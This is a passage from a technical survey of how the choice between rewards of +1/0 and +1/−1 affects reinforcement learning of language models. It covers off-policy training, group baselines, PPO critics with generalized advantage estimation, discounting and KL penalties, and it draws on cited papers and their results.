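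The benefit didn't extend to harder problems either. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3 per cent over three runs with the fixed advantage and 32.3 per cent over three runs with group normalization. The fixed-advantage runs ranged from 21.4 to 43.4 per cent.

The study's main limitation for choosing between +1/0 and +1/−1 is that it has no arm with raw rewards of 1 and 0. The fixed advantage both stopped subtracting the group mean and gave failures a negative weight. If raw 1/0 had also scored around 74 per cent, the benefit would come from leaving the rewards uncentred, and a designer could use either pair of rewards in this setting. If it had scored around 28 per cent, the benefit would come from the −1, and the choice would matter.

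### When an older model wrote the responses

Most training runs are at least slightly off-policy. As Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) explain in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, programs usually generate a large batch of responses and split it into several updates, so the model has changed by the second update. Systems that generate and train at the same time add a further delay between generating a response and training on it.

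Suppose a policy $\mu$ produced the responses and the program applies the raw update to the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The last term is $c$ times a supervised-learning gradient, which trains the model to reproduce every response sampled from $\mu$, correct or not. When $\pi_\theta$ equals $\mu$, this term is zero because the model already matches the data as well as it can. Once the two policies differ, a positive $c$ pulls the model back toward $\mu$ and a negative $c$ pushes it further away. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives the same decomposition for a baseline set below the group mean, where the extra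 term makes the model imitate an older version of itself.

Under +1/0, the raw off-policy update is supervised learning on the correct responses alone. The +1/−1 update is twice the +1/0 update minus the update from supervised learning on all the responses. Replacing 0 with −1 therefore adds a term that pushes the new policy away from the old one, so the two conventions no longer have the same optimum.

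### Why a reward of −1 has no floor

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write out the objective that raw +1/−1 rewards maximize on stored responses:

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The first sum can't exceed zero, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the second has no such limit. As the probability of any single stored wrong answer approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the objective goes to plus infinity. The optimizer can therefore keep improving the objective indefinitely by making an already improbable answer less probable.

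In on-policy training, the model rarely samples a wrong answer that has become improbable, so that answer is rarely penalized. In the two-response example, suppose the old policy answered correctly a quarter of the time and the current one does so 99 per cent of the time. On fresh responses, failures push the parameter $\theta$ by an average of $0.01\times0.99$, or about 0.01. On the stored responses, three quarters of which are wrong, they push it by $0.75\times0.99$, or about 0.74. This push is 75 times as strong, and it doesn't weaken as the model improves. With only two possible responses, the only harm is that $\theta$ keeps growing. In a language model, however, all prompts share the same parameters, and probability taken from stored wrong answers can go to nonsensical text that isn't among the stored responses.

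Le Roux and colleagues observed this failure in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the model to generate 16 solutions per GSM8K question, scored each solution +1 or −1, and trained the model on the stored solutions without a baseline or KL penalty. Raw REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its responses lacked even the phrase that introduces the final answer. Their code also divided the loss by response length, so some of the damage could come from the length effect of raw negative rewards.

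Dropping all the wrong solutions from the data, which is what an endpoint of 0 does, made training stable. But accuracy ended up substantially lower than with the method they propose. That method, TOPR, keeps the full weight on correct responses and multiplies the weight of each wrong one by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right).$$

This factor goes to zero as a wrong answer becomes improbable, so training gradually stops pushing the answer's probability down, as it would with on-policy sampling. TOPR treats each response according to the sign of its reward. With +1/0 there are no negative rewards, so TOPR reduces to supervised learning on correct answers and its main feature is never used.

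With the brake in place, Le Roux and colleagues could look for the best balance between successes and failures. They subtracted a baseline $c$ from the +1/−1 rewards, which amounts to using endpoints of $1-c$ and $-1-c$. If a share $p$ of the stored responses is correct, the correct ones then carry the following share of the total weight:

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}.$$

Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH peaked when this share was about 10 to 20 per cent. Solving for the endpoints shows that the best pair depends on the data.

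| Correct responses in the data | Endpoints for a 10% share | Endpoints for a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 / −1 | +1.38 / −0.62 |
| 50% | +0.2 / −1.8 | +0.4 / −1.6 |

With TOPR, plain +1/−1 rewards already fall in the best range on data from a hard problem set, but they put too much weight on successes when half the data is correct. Without TOPR's taper on updates from wrong answers, a reward of −1.8 for those answers would make the collapse worse.

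### Can reweighting remove the effect of the shift?

The exact correction for stale responses is to weight each term by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the older policy was. Lei and colleagues prove that the correct weight for each token is the product of the probability ratios of all tokens up to and including it. These products vary wildly for responses of 10,000 tokens or more, so most code uses only the current token's ratio.

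That shortcut gives the wrong gradient for the reward but handles a constant shift correctly. Fix the text before token $t$ and average over the next token $v$:

$$\sum_v \mu(v)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\mu(v)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)=0.$$

This holds for every preceding text, whichever policy wrote it. Adding a constant to all rewards therefore has no effect on average, provided the old policy could have produced every token that the current one can. The argument fails with clipping, which replaces some ratios or discards their terms, and with length averaging. A PPO-style loss with raw rewards is much less sensitive to the shift than the uncorrected update, but it becomes more sensitive as more tokens reach the clipping limits.

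### How low should the baseline be?

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the uncorrected update with rewards $r-V$, where $V$ is an adjustable baseline. They ask where the policy ends up if training continues on the same data indefinitely. Their theorem covers a softmax policy in which each possible answer has its own parameter. Let $V^\mu$ be the average reward of the policy that produced the data. If $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the policy converges to

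$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau,\;0\big)}{V^\mu-V},$$

where the number $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This limit policy earns at least as much reward as $\mu$. As $V$ rises toward $V^\mu$, it keeps fewer and fewer answers. Once $V$ reaches $V^\mu$ it generally keeps only one, and above $V^\mu$ the answer it settles on can depend on where training started.

With raw rewards, $V=0$, so the theorem's safe case is a positive average reward. Under +1/0, the average reward is the pass rate $p$, which is positive whenever the data contains at least one correct answer. Under +1/−1, it is $2p-1$, which is positive only if the old policy solved the prompt more than half the time. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, it is −0.8, well into the range where the policy collapses onto one answer.

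The endpoints matter even on the safe side. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers and one wrong answer, with the probabilities below.

| Answer | Old policy | Limit under +1/0 | Limit under +1/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct, rare | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

In both limits, the policy solves the prompt every time. With +1/0, the correct answers keep their original proportions, while with +1/−1 the rarer one disappears. Using +½/−½ would give the same limit as +1/−1, so the limit here depends on where zero lies relative to the two rewards, not on the size of the gap between them.

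Arnal and colleagues first confirmed the transition in a simulation with 100 possible actions, where the old policy's average reward was about 0.54. When the baseline crossed that value, the final policy went from using many actions to using only one, and repeating the procedure with fresh data from the new policy couldn't restore the lost actions. Setting the baseline very low avoided this but slowed learning a lot.

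They then trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with rewards of +1 and −1 and eight responses per prompt. The model that generated the responses was updated only every 250 steps, so the data was very stale. Because a single $V$ can't suit prompts with different pass rates, they set $V$ to the group mean plus a small offset $\delta V$. All seven Llama runs with an offset of zero eventually collapsed. With an offset of −0.1, training was more stable, and accuracy rose faster and reached a higher level than with GRPO under the same delay.

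These experiments show how sensitive stale training is to a shift of any kind. They don't compare +1/0 with +1/−1, because subtracting the group mean removes the original shift in the rewards. An offset of −0.1 is only a twentieth of the gap between +1 and −1, but it gives every response in an all-wrong group a positive advantage of 0.1. With 1/0 rewards the gap is half as large, so the equivalent offset is −0.05. Keeping −0.1 would double the pull toward the old policy relative to the correctness signal.

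Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask whether an optimal policy would remain unchanged if training started from it. They prove that, without a KL penalty, it can do so only if each response whose reward differs from the baseline has a weight proportional to $\pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Raw updates weight all responses equally. Under +1/0, a wrong answer's reward equals the baseline of zero, so the condition applies only to correct answers. The policy that gives correct answers in the same proportions as $\mu$ satisfies it. Under +1/−1, the condition also applies to wrong answers, and it fails because an optimal policy never gives them, so their weight would have to be zero. Training with +1/−1 on stored data that contains mistakes therefore changes even an optimal policy.

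Cao and colleagues also interpret the offset in Arnal and colleagues' method as a form of pessimism. In reinforcement learning from stored data, pessimism means treating actions that the data barely covers as poor, because the learner may be overestimating them. The supervised term does this by keeping the policy near responses in the data. Their performance guarantee with this term requires the data to cover only the policy they compare against, while the guarantee without it requires the data to cover every policy that training might consider. The offset in their theorem is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts, so a large dataset needs only a small offset. Both guarantees assume a KL penalty, which the original experiments didn't use, so they support the general idea better than the specific value −0.1.

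### A baseline that gives zero a meaning again

A method can also subtract the group mean for some groups and a fixed number for others. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, use the baseline

$$\max(R_{\min},\ \text{group mean}),$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. They designed it for graded rewards, where a bad answer in a worse group can get a positive advantage. In one of their examples, a failed response with a reward of −1 sits in a group with a mean of −1.125. Subtracting the mean gives it an advantage of +0.125, so training would reinforce a failure. With $R_{\min}=0$ the advantage is −1. In one batch from early in training, 18 per cent of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

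Right-or-wrong rewards can't produce that error, because a wrong answer never scores above its group's mean. The choice of endpoints still matters, though, because the limit is fixed. One example is a group of eight with $R_{\min}=0$.

| Correct responses | Rewards | Group mean | Baseline | Advantage of a correct / wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 | 0 | none / −1 |
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | none / 0 |
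| 2 | +1 / −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 / −1 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 6 | +1 / −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −1.5 |
| 6 | 1 / 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.25 / −0.75 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the group mean is never below zero, so the limit has no effect and the method is ordinary centring. With +1 and −1, the limit applies whenever fewer than half the responses are correct, and those groups train on raw rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation wouldn't undo this, because it rescales the two advantages without changing their ratio. Getting the same behaviour with rewards of 1 and 0 requires setting $R_{\min}$ to ½.

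Garg and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned to judge which of two solutions was correct, with four reward levels from −2 to 1. The model trained on programming scored 61.7 per cent on mathematics, compared with 60.2 per cent when trained with the plain group mean, but its programming score was lower, at 65.5 per cent compared with 67.1. The model trained on mathematics gained only 0.2 points on programming and lost 1.5 on mathematics. The gain on unfamiliar tasks is small, and because the rewards were graded, the experiment can't show whether the limit helps when answers are marked only right or wrong.

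## Do the endpoints matter when a learned critic supplies the baseline?

PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a critic trained on the same rewards. Once the critic has learned to predict them, switching from +1/0 to +1/−1 only doubles the advantages. Before that, a wrong answer may get zero advantage under +1/0 and a large negative advantage under +1/−1. This difference fades as the critic improves, unless the designer also discounts later rewards, which changes the best policy.

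### From predictions to advantages

Write $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction of the final reward at the prefix $s_t$, which is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the response. In a response of $T$ tokens, numbered from 0 to $T-1$, only the last token earns a reward, $r$. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures how much a token changes the prediction:

$$\delta_t=\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\ \text{ for } t<T-1,\qquad \delta_{T-1}=r-V(s_{T-1}).$$

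The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of a reward for each token of delay. At the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the actual reward replaces the next prediction.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors of a token and all later tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones:

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$, a token's advantage is its own TD error, so the advantage of every token but the last depends entirely on the critic. At $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel and leave $r-V(s_t)$, which is noisier but gives the right gradient on average even when the critic is poor.

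### Once the critic has learned the rewards

Suppose $\gamma=1$, and let $p(s)$ be the probability that a response continuing from prefix $s$ is correct. The critic's ideal prediction is $b+(a-b)\,p(s)$, which is $p(s)$ under +1/0 and $2p(s)-1$ under +1/−1.

If every reward $r$ becomes $\alpha r+\beta$ and every prediction $V$ becomes $\alpha V+\beta$, the TD errors become

$$(\alpha V(s_{t+1})+\beta)-(\alpha V(s_t)+\beta)=\alpha\,\delta_t$$

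before the last token and $(\alpha r+\beta)-(\alpha V(s_{T-1})+\beta)=\alpha\,\delta_{T-1}$ at the last token. The shift cancels and every advantage grows by the factor $\alpha$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.25 and $\lambda=1$, the first token gets +0.75 in a correct response and −0.25 in a wrong one under +1/0, compared with +1.5 and −0.5 under +1/−1.

The penalty from a reward of −1 therefore depends on how hard the prompt is. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with rewards of +1 and −1. Among failed responses of more than 20,000 tokens, the average advantage was close to zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. This fits the formula, which gives a wrong answer an advantage of $-2p$ at the first token when $\lambda=1$.

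Standardizing the advantages over the batch removes the remaining factor of two. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) argues against this step because the advantages should shrink as the policy approaches its best performance, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns the remaining noise into large updates. It adds that subtracting the batch mean can make a small positive advantage negative. Without standardization, the factor of two stays and affects the optimizer as it does in Dr. GRPO.

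### Before the critic has learned them

Suppose the critic predicts 0 for every prefix, which is roughly how it starts if its output layer has very small weights. Every TD error except the last is zero, so with $\gamma=1$ the advantage is $\lambda^{T-1-t}\,r$. The table shows this advantage for a wrong response.

| Tokens before the final one | +1/0, any $\lambda$ | +1/−1, $\lambda=0.95$ | +1/−1, $\lambda=0.99$ | +1/−1, $\lambda=1$ |
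|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.61 | −1 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.006 | −0.37 | −1 |

With $\lambda=1$, this is raw REINFORCE, and the two conventions differ only in scale and noise when training is on-policy. With $\lambda<1$, the difference doesn't average out, because the update for a token depends on how many tokens follow it, and the token itself can affect that number.

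Suppose the model can either stop now or write another 50 tokens, and its answer will be wrong either way. Under +1/−1 with $\lambda=0.95$, stopping gets an advantage of −1 and continuing gets −0.08, so training makes stopping less likely. Under +1/0, both get 0. If the answer will be right either way, both conventions give +1 for stopping and +0.08 for continuing, so training favours stopping. While the critic predicts zero, the advantage depends on $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ only through their product, so $\lambda$ works like a discount factor.

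Some recipes raise $\lambda$ for longer responses so that the reward still reaches the early tokens. Shen and colleagues use the rule $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,T)$ from *VAPO* (2025). Under this rule, the first token of any long response receives about 51 per cent of the final TD error. With an untrained critic, a reward of −1 would therefore substantially lower the probability of every token in a wrong answer.

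### Does a negative reward make responses longer?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO with $\lambda<1$ favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Their Theorem 1 concerns the average PPO loss over a response, which is proportional to $-\frac1T\sum_t A_t$. With $\gamma=1$, adding up the advantages counts each TD error $\delta_k$ with weight

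$$w_k=1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^k=\frac{1-\lambda^{k+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

In a long response, the last weight is close to $1/(1-\lambda)$. Let $R=r-V(s_{T-1})$ be the final TD error, and suppose that no earlier TD error exceeds $\epsilon$ in size. The average loss is then proportional to a main term, $-R/\big((1-\lambda)\,T\big)$, plus an error term of size at most about $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$.

With $\lambda=0.95$ and $R=-0.5$, the main term is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues infer that minimizing the loss will favor the longer response. When $R$ is positive, the loss is negative and is lowest for short responses.

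To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, on four olympiad problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every response earned −0.5, their reward for a wrong answer in the required box. During training, responses grew longer and the policy loss fell, and the two were strongly correlated.

With a constant reward of −0.5, a critic that predicted −0.5 everywhere would give every token an advantage of zero. Any systematic pressure on length in this experiment must therefore come from the critic's errors. The loss would also fall as the critic learned the reward, even if length stayed the same, so the correlation is weak evidence that longer responses caused the fall. The experiment didn't include a run with a constant reward of 0 or +0.5, which would have shown whether the sign matters.

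### Testing the theorem's assumptions

A lower loss for long responses doesn't by itself make them more probable, because PPO changes the probabilities of tokens it has already sampled and doesn't differentiate with respect to $T$. When $\lambda=1$, for example, the main term of the loss is $-R$ for a response of any length, but averaging over the response still penalizes each token of a short wrong answer more than each token of a long one, as it does in GRPO. The choice between stopping and continuing is a better argument for the theorem's conclusion, but it applies only while the critic's predictions are near zero.

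The theorem also assumes that $R$ has the same sign as $r$. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this holds because the critic starts near zero and a penalty keeps its predictions close to their previous values, so the predictions settle somewhere between zero and the reward. But the previous values also move with each update, so the penalty slows the critic without stopping it short of the reward. If each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance to a constant reward, less than 1 per cent of the original distance is left after 50 updates.

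The assumption that TD errors are small is also demanding. To guarantee that the main term outweighs the error term, $\epsilon$ must be below about $|R|/T$, which is 0.00005 for $R=-0.5$ and 10,000 tokens. The true chance of success can change much faster than that. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated this chance by sampling many continuations from points within a response. In one example, a single false claim lowered it by 0.992, while an ordinary PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Over training, the critic got the direction of such changes right only about half the time. The theorem's assumption applies to the critic's predictions rather than the true chances, so a critic that misses these jumps is more likely to satisfy it than one that follows them.

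An exact formula avoids both assumptions. Since $A_t=\delta_t+\lambda A_{t+1}$ and the TD errors add up to $r-V(s_0)$ when $\gamma=1$, summing over the response gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A_t=\frac{r-V(s_0)-\lambda A_0}{1-\lambda}.$$

In a long response with $\lambda=0.95$, the first token's advantage $A_0$ depends mostly on how the critic's prediction changes over the first few dozen tokens, so it is small if the prediction hardly changes there. The sign of the total depends on whether the response did better or worse than the critic predicted from the prompt. With a trained critic, the reward for a wrong answer is below that prediction by $p$ under +1/0 and by $2p$ under +1/−1, so the total is negative under both. The sign of the reward itself determines the sign of the total only if the critic is stuck at zero.

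In practice, response length doesn't follow the sign of the reward. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with rewards of +1 and −1 and $\lambda=0.95$. The model's responses became much shorter, and its accuracy fell. The critic had been initialized from a reward model that gave lower scores to less complete responses. Its predictions therefore rose along each response, and early tokens got positive advantages whether or not the answer was right. With $\lambda=0.95$, a rise of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens can cancel the effect of a final TD error of −1 on an early token's advantage.

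Responses can also grow without a negative reward for wrong answers. Hu and colleagues used rewards of 1 and 0, and response length rose steadily in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) also used 1 and 0, with $\lambda=0.95$ and a per-token KL penalty. Length grew when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, but not when it was trained on programming or when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on mathematics. The model and the task therefore affect length even when the endpoints stay the same.

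### Discounting changes the goal

With $\gamma<1$, the choice of endpoints matters even if the critic is perfect. A response of $T$ tokens has a discounted reward of $\gamma^{T-1}r$. This is 0 at any length for a wrong answer scored 0, but for a wrong answer scored −1, the penalty shrinks as the response gets longer. With $\gamma=0.999$, the penalty is 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.007 after 5,000. If the model can't solve a problem, its best policy under +1/−1 is to write until the length limit, while under +1/0 every length is equally good.

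The two conventions can also give different results on problems the model can solve. Suppose the model can answer after 1,000 tokens with a 40 per cent chance of success, or after 2,000 tokens with a 50 per cent chance.

| Response | Chance of success | Expected discounted reward, +1/0 | Expected discounted reward, +1/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 40% | 0.147 | −0.074 |
| 2,000 tokens | 50% | 0.068 | 0 |

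The shorter response is better under +1/0 and the longer one under +1/−1. In general, adding a constant $c$ to both endpoints adds $c\,\mathbb E[\gamma^{T-1}]$ to the objective, so a negative $c$ favors longer responses. A better critic would estimate this objective more accurately but wouldn't change it.

Most recipes for language models avoid the problem by setting $\gamma=1$. Fatemi and colleagues recommend this too, and prefer to encourage short responses by setting $\lambda<1$ instead. They point out that with discounting, rewards that require a long chain of reasoning have almost no effect on the model, and successive predictions are forced to differ.

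### A shift as a different first prediction

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides a precedent for the effect of an untrained critic. It studies agents that learn a Q-function, an estimate of the future reward from each action, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Adding $c$ to the reward at every step raises all the correct estimates by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so a network that starts near zero is too low by that much more. It behaves the same as a network that learns the original rewards from a starting estimate of $-c/(1-\gamma)$.

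A negative shift therefore makes the starting estimates optimistic. As the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action falls towards the shifted reward, so untried actions look better by comparison. Sun and colleagues found that a negative shift greatly sped up learning in a maze where only the goal gave a reward. A positive shift has the opposite effect and keeps the agent close to actions it knows, which helps when it must learn from a fixed dataset.

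The same translation works for PPO's critic with $\gamma=1$ and a single reward at the end. Predicting 0 under +1/−1 is equivalent to predicting ½ under +1/0 and then doubling the advantages. So a critic that starts at zero predicts a pass rate of 0 under +1/0 and 50 per cent under +1/−1. The prediction of 0 is closer for prompts with a true pass rate below 25 per cent, and 50 per cent is closer above that.

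An optimistic critic affects exploration less in PPO than in Q-learning. PPO samples tokens from the policy rather than picking the action with the highest predicted value, so the critic doesn't directly steer it towards untried answers. The critic's optimism lowers the probability of sampled failures, and that probability can shift to any other answer, including wrong ones.

A critic can also start at the right place for any endpoints. Qi and colleagues confine its predictions to the range of the reward:

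$$V=b+(a-b)\left(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\right),$$

where $z$ is the raw output of the network. When $z$ is 0, the prediction is midway between the endpoints, at ½ under +1/0 and at 0 under +1/−1. The initial predictions then shift with the rewards, and from the first step the advantages under the two conventions differ only by the factor of two. Qi and colleagues introduced the bound for another reason: with $\lambda=0.99$, an ordinary critic made predictions far outside the possible range and training became unstable.

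### Loss, clipping and pretraining

Most critics learn by minimizing the squared difference between their prediction and the final reward. Switching from +1/0 to +1/−1 doubles each error and quadruples the loss, so the two runs' loss curves aren't directly comparable. If the critic and the policy share layers, the larger loss also changes the balance between their losses. With separate networks, AdamW largely cancels the change in gradient scale, but the critic's predictions still have to change twice as much.

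Gradient-norm clipping can take effect much more often for a critic than for a policy. Shen and colleagues found that the critic's new output layer, with only 2,048 parameters, accounted for over 99 per cent of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates. A clipping limit of 1 shortened 99.7 per cent of the critic's gradients, and a limit of 10 shortened 12.5 per cent, but the final loss was the same. Their rewards were +1 and −1, so using their limit of 10 with +1/0 rewards would allow gradients twice as large relative to the gap between the two rewards.

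Many PPO programs also limit how far a prediction can move in one round of training. If $V^{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the round and $\bar V$ is the new prediction confined to the band $V^{\text{old}}\pm\epsilon_v$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\max\big\{(V-r)^2,\ (\bar V-r)^2\big\}.$$

Once the prediction moves past the edge of the band towards the reward, the second term is larger and no longer depends on $V$, so the gradient is zero. *T1* (2026), a recipe for training terminal agents, sets $\epsilon_v$ to 0.2, which is a fifth of the reward gap under +1/0 and a tenth under +1/−1. Correcting an error as large as the gap therefore takes about five rounds under +1/0 and ten under +1/−1. Doubling $\epsilon_v$ under +1/−1 removes this difference.

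A critic that predicts probabilities over a grid of possible rewards, as in *Start Classifying* (2026), avoids the quadrupled loss. It learns by cross-entropy, a loss on those probabilities, so the loss stays the same if the grid and its smoothing are stretched along with the rewards. However, a grid from 0 to 1 doesn't include −1, so switching from +1/0 to +1/−1 rewards requires changing the grid.

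Pretraining the critic shortens or removes the phase in which the endpoints matter. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on their final rewards. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast stage as the critic finding the range of the rewards, and the slow stage as the critic learning which tokens help. The fast stage removes most of the difference between the two conventions. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, plain PPO scored 5.6 per cent. With pretraining, it scored 29.4 per cent when the policy and critic used the same $\lambda$, and 41.9 per cent when they used separate values. Pretraining may not always be necessary, since Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it on a set of 1,460 solvable problems.

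A pretrained critic predicts values on the scale of the rewards it was trained on. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, a critic trained on +1/0 predicts 0.1, but the correct prediction under +1/−1 is −0.8. With $\lambda=1$, reusing the critic under +1/−1 without conversion gives a wrong answer an advantage of −1.1 at the first token instead of −0.2. Replacing each prediction $V$ with $2V-1$ fixes this. *T1* reused critic weights from an earlier run and recalibrated them with two rounds of fresh responses before training the policy, which would also correct a mismatch if two rounds are enough.

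### Open-Reasoner-Zero's settings

Hu and colleagues' settings for Open-Reasoner-Zero make PPO unusually insensitive to the endpoints. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, there is no discounting and each advantage is $r-V(s_t)$. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, switching from +1/0 to +1/−1 turns each advantage $A$ into $2A-1$. Their code then standardizes the advantages over the batch, which removes both the doubling and the shift. The two conventions therefore give the same standardized advantages before the critic has learned anything and again once it has learned the rewards.

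They can differ in between, or if the critic starts with random predictions, as it does in Open-Reasoner-Zero. The same random errors are half as large relative to the reward gap under +1/−1, so they distort the standardized advantages less. This phase is probably short, because the critic takes twelve optimizer steps for each policy step and its learning rate is five times as high.

It is less clear whether $\lambda=1$ is a good choice for other reasons. Hu and colleagues found it ideal for training at scale. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards of 1 and 0. Its average accuracy was 38.8 per cent with $\lambda=1$ and 38.9 per cent with a $\lambda$ that depended on length. Yuan and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1, and their model scored 29.4 per cent on AIME with $\lambda=1$ for the policy and 41.9 per cent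 with $\lambda=0.99$.

Fatemi and colleagues warn that $\lambda=1$ is unstable. When they used it on four unsolvable problems, the critic's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100, although the reward was always −0.5. This growth is hard to attribute to $\lambda$ itself, because with $\gamma=\lambda=1$ the critic's predictions cancel in the target $A_t+V(s_t)$, leaving exactly the reward $r$. The growth suggests instead that the code combined predictions from different versions of the critic, or added something else to the reward.

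## How do the endpoints interact with a KL penalty?

A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own starting checkpoint. The penalty and the reward are in the same units, so the gap between the correct and incorrect rewards determines how far the model should move to get more answers right. Switching from +1/0 to +1/−1 doubles that gap, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalty's coefficient. GRPO avoids this by normalizing the correctness rewards first and keeping the penalty separate.

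### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a response $y$, let $D(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be the log ratio of its probabilities under the current policy and the reference. The KL divergence is the average of $D$ over the current policy's own responses. The ordinary objective is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]-\beta_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

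*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta_{\text{KL}}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta_{\text{KL}}}}{Z},$$

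where $Z$ is a normalizing constant. Every correct response has its reference probability multiplied by the same factor $e^{a/\beta_{\text{KL}}}/Z$, and every wrong one by $e^{b/\beta_{\text{KL}}}/Z$. Adding up each kind and dividing one total by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{(a-b)/\beta_{\text{KL}}}.$$

The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{(a-b)/\beta_{\text{KL}}}$. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same result for rewards of 1 and 0, where the log odds rise by $1/\beta_{\text{KL}}$. Shifting both rewards by the same amount has no effect, since the factor depends only on the gap $a-b$. Doubling the gap has the same effect as halving $\beta_{\text{KL}}$.

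| Reference pass rate | $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ | Best pass rate, +1/0 | Best pass rate, +1/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 40.5% | 64.9% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 64.9% | 93.2% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 2.2% | 99.8% |

With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the choice of endpoints hardly changes the best achievable pass rate on a prompt that the reference model solves a fifth of the time. The choice matters a great deal on a prompt that the reference model solves one time in a million, but training would rarely find a correct answer to such a prompt.

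In theory, a larger gap doesn't make the correct answers less varied, because the best policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions. In practice, a language model may be unable to represent that policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty then favours policies that concentrate on a few correct answers, because any gain in pass rate raises the objective more than the loss of variety lowers it. Moving to +1/−1 without raising $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ would also push training towards such policies.

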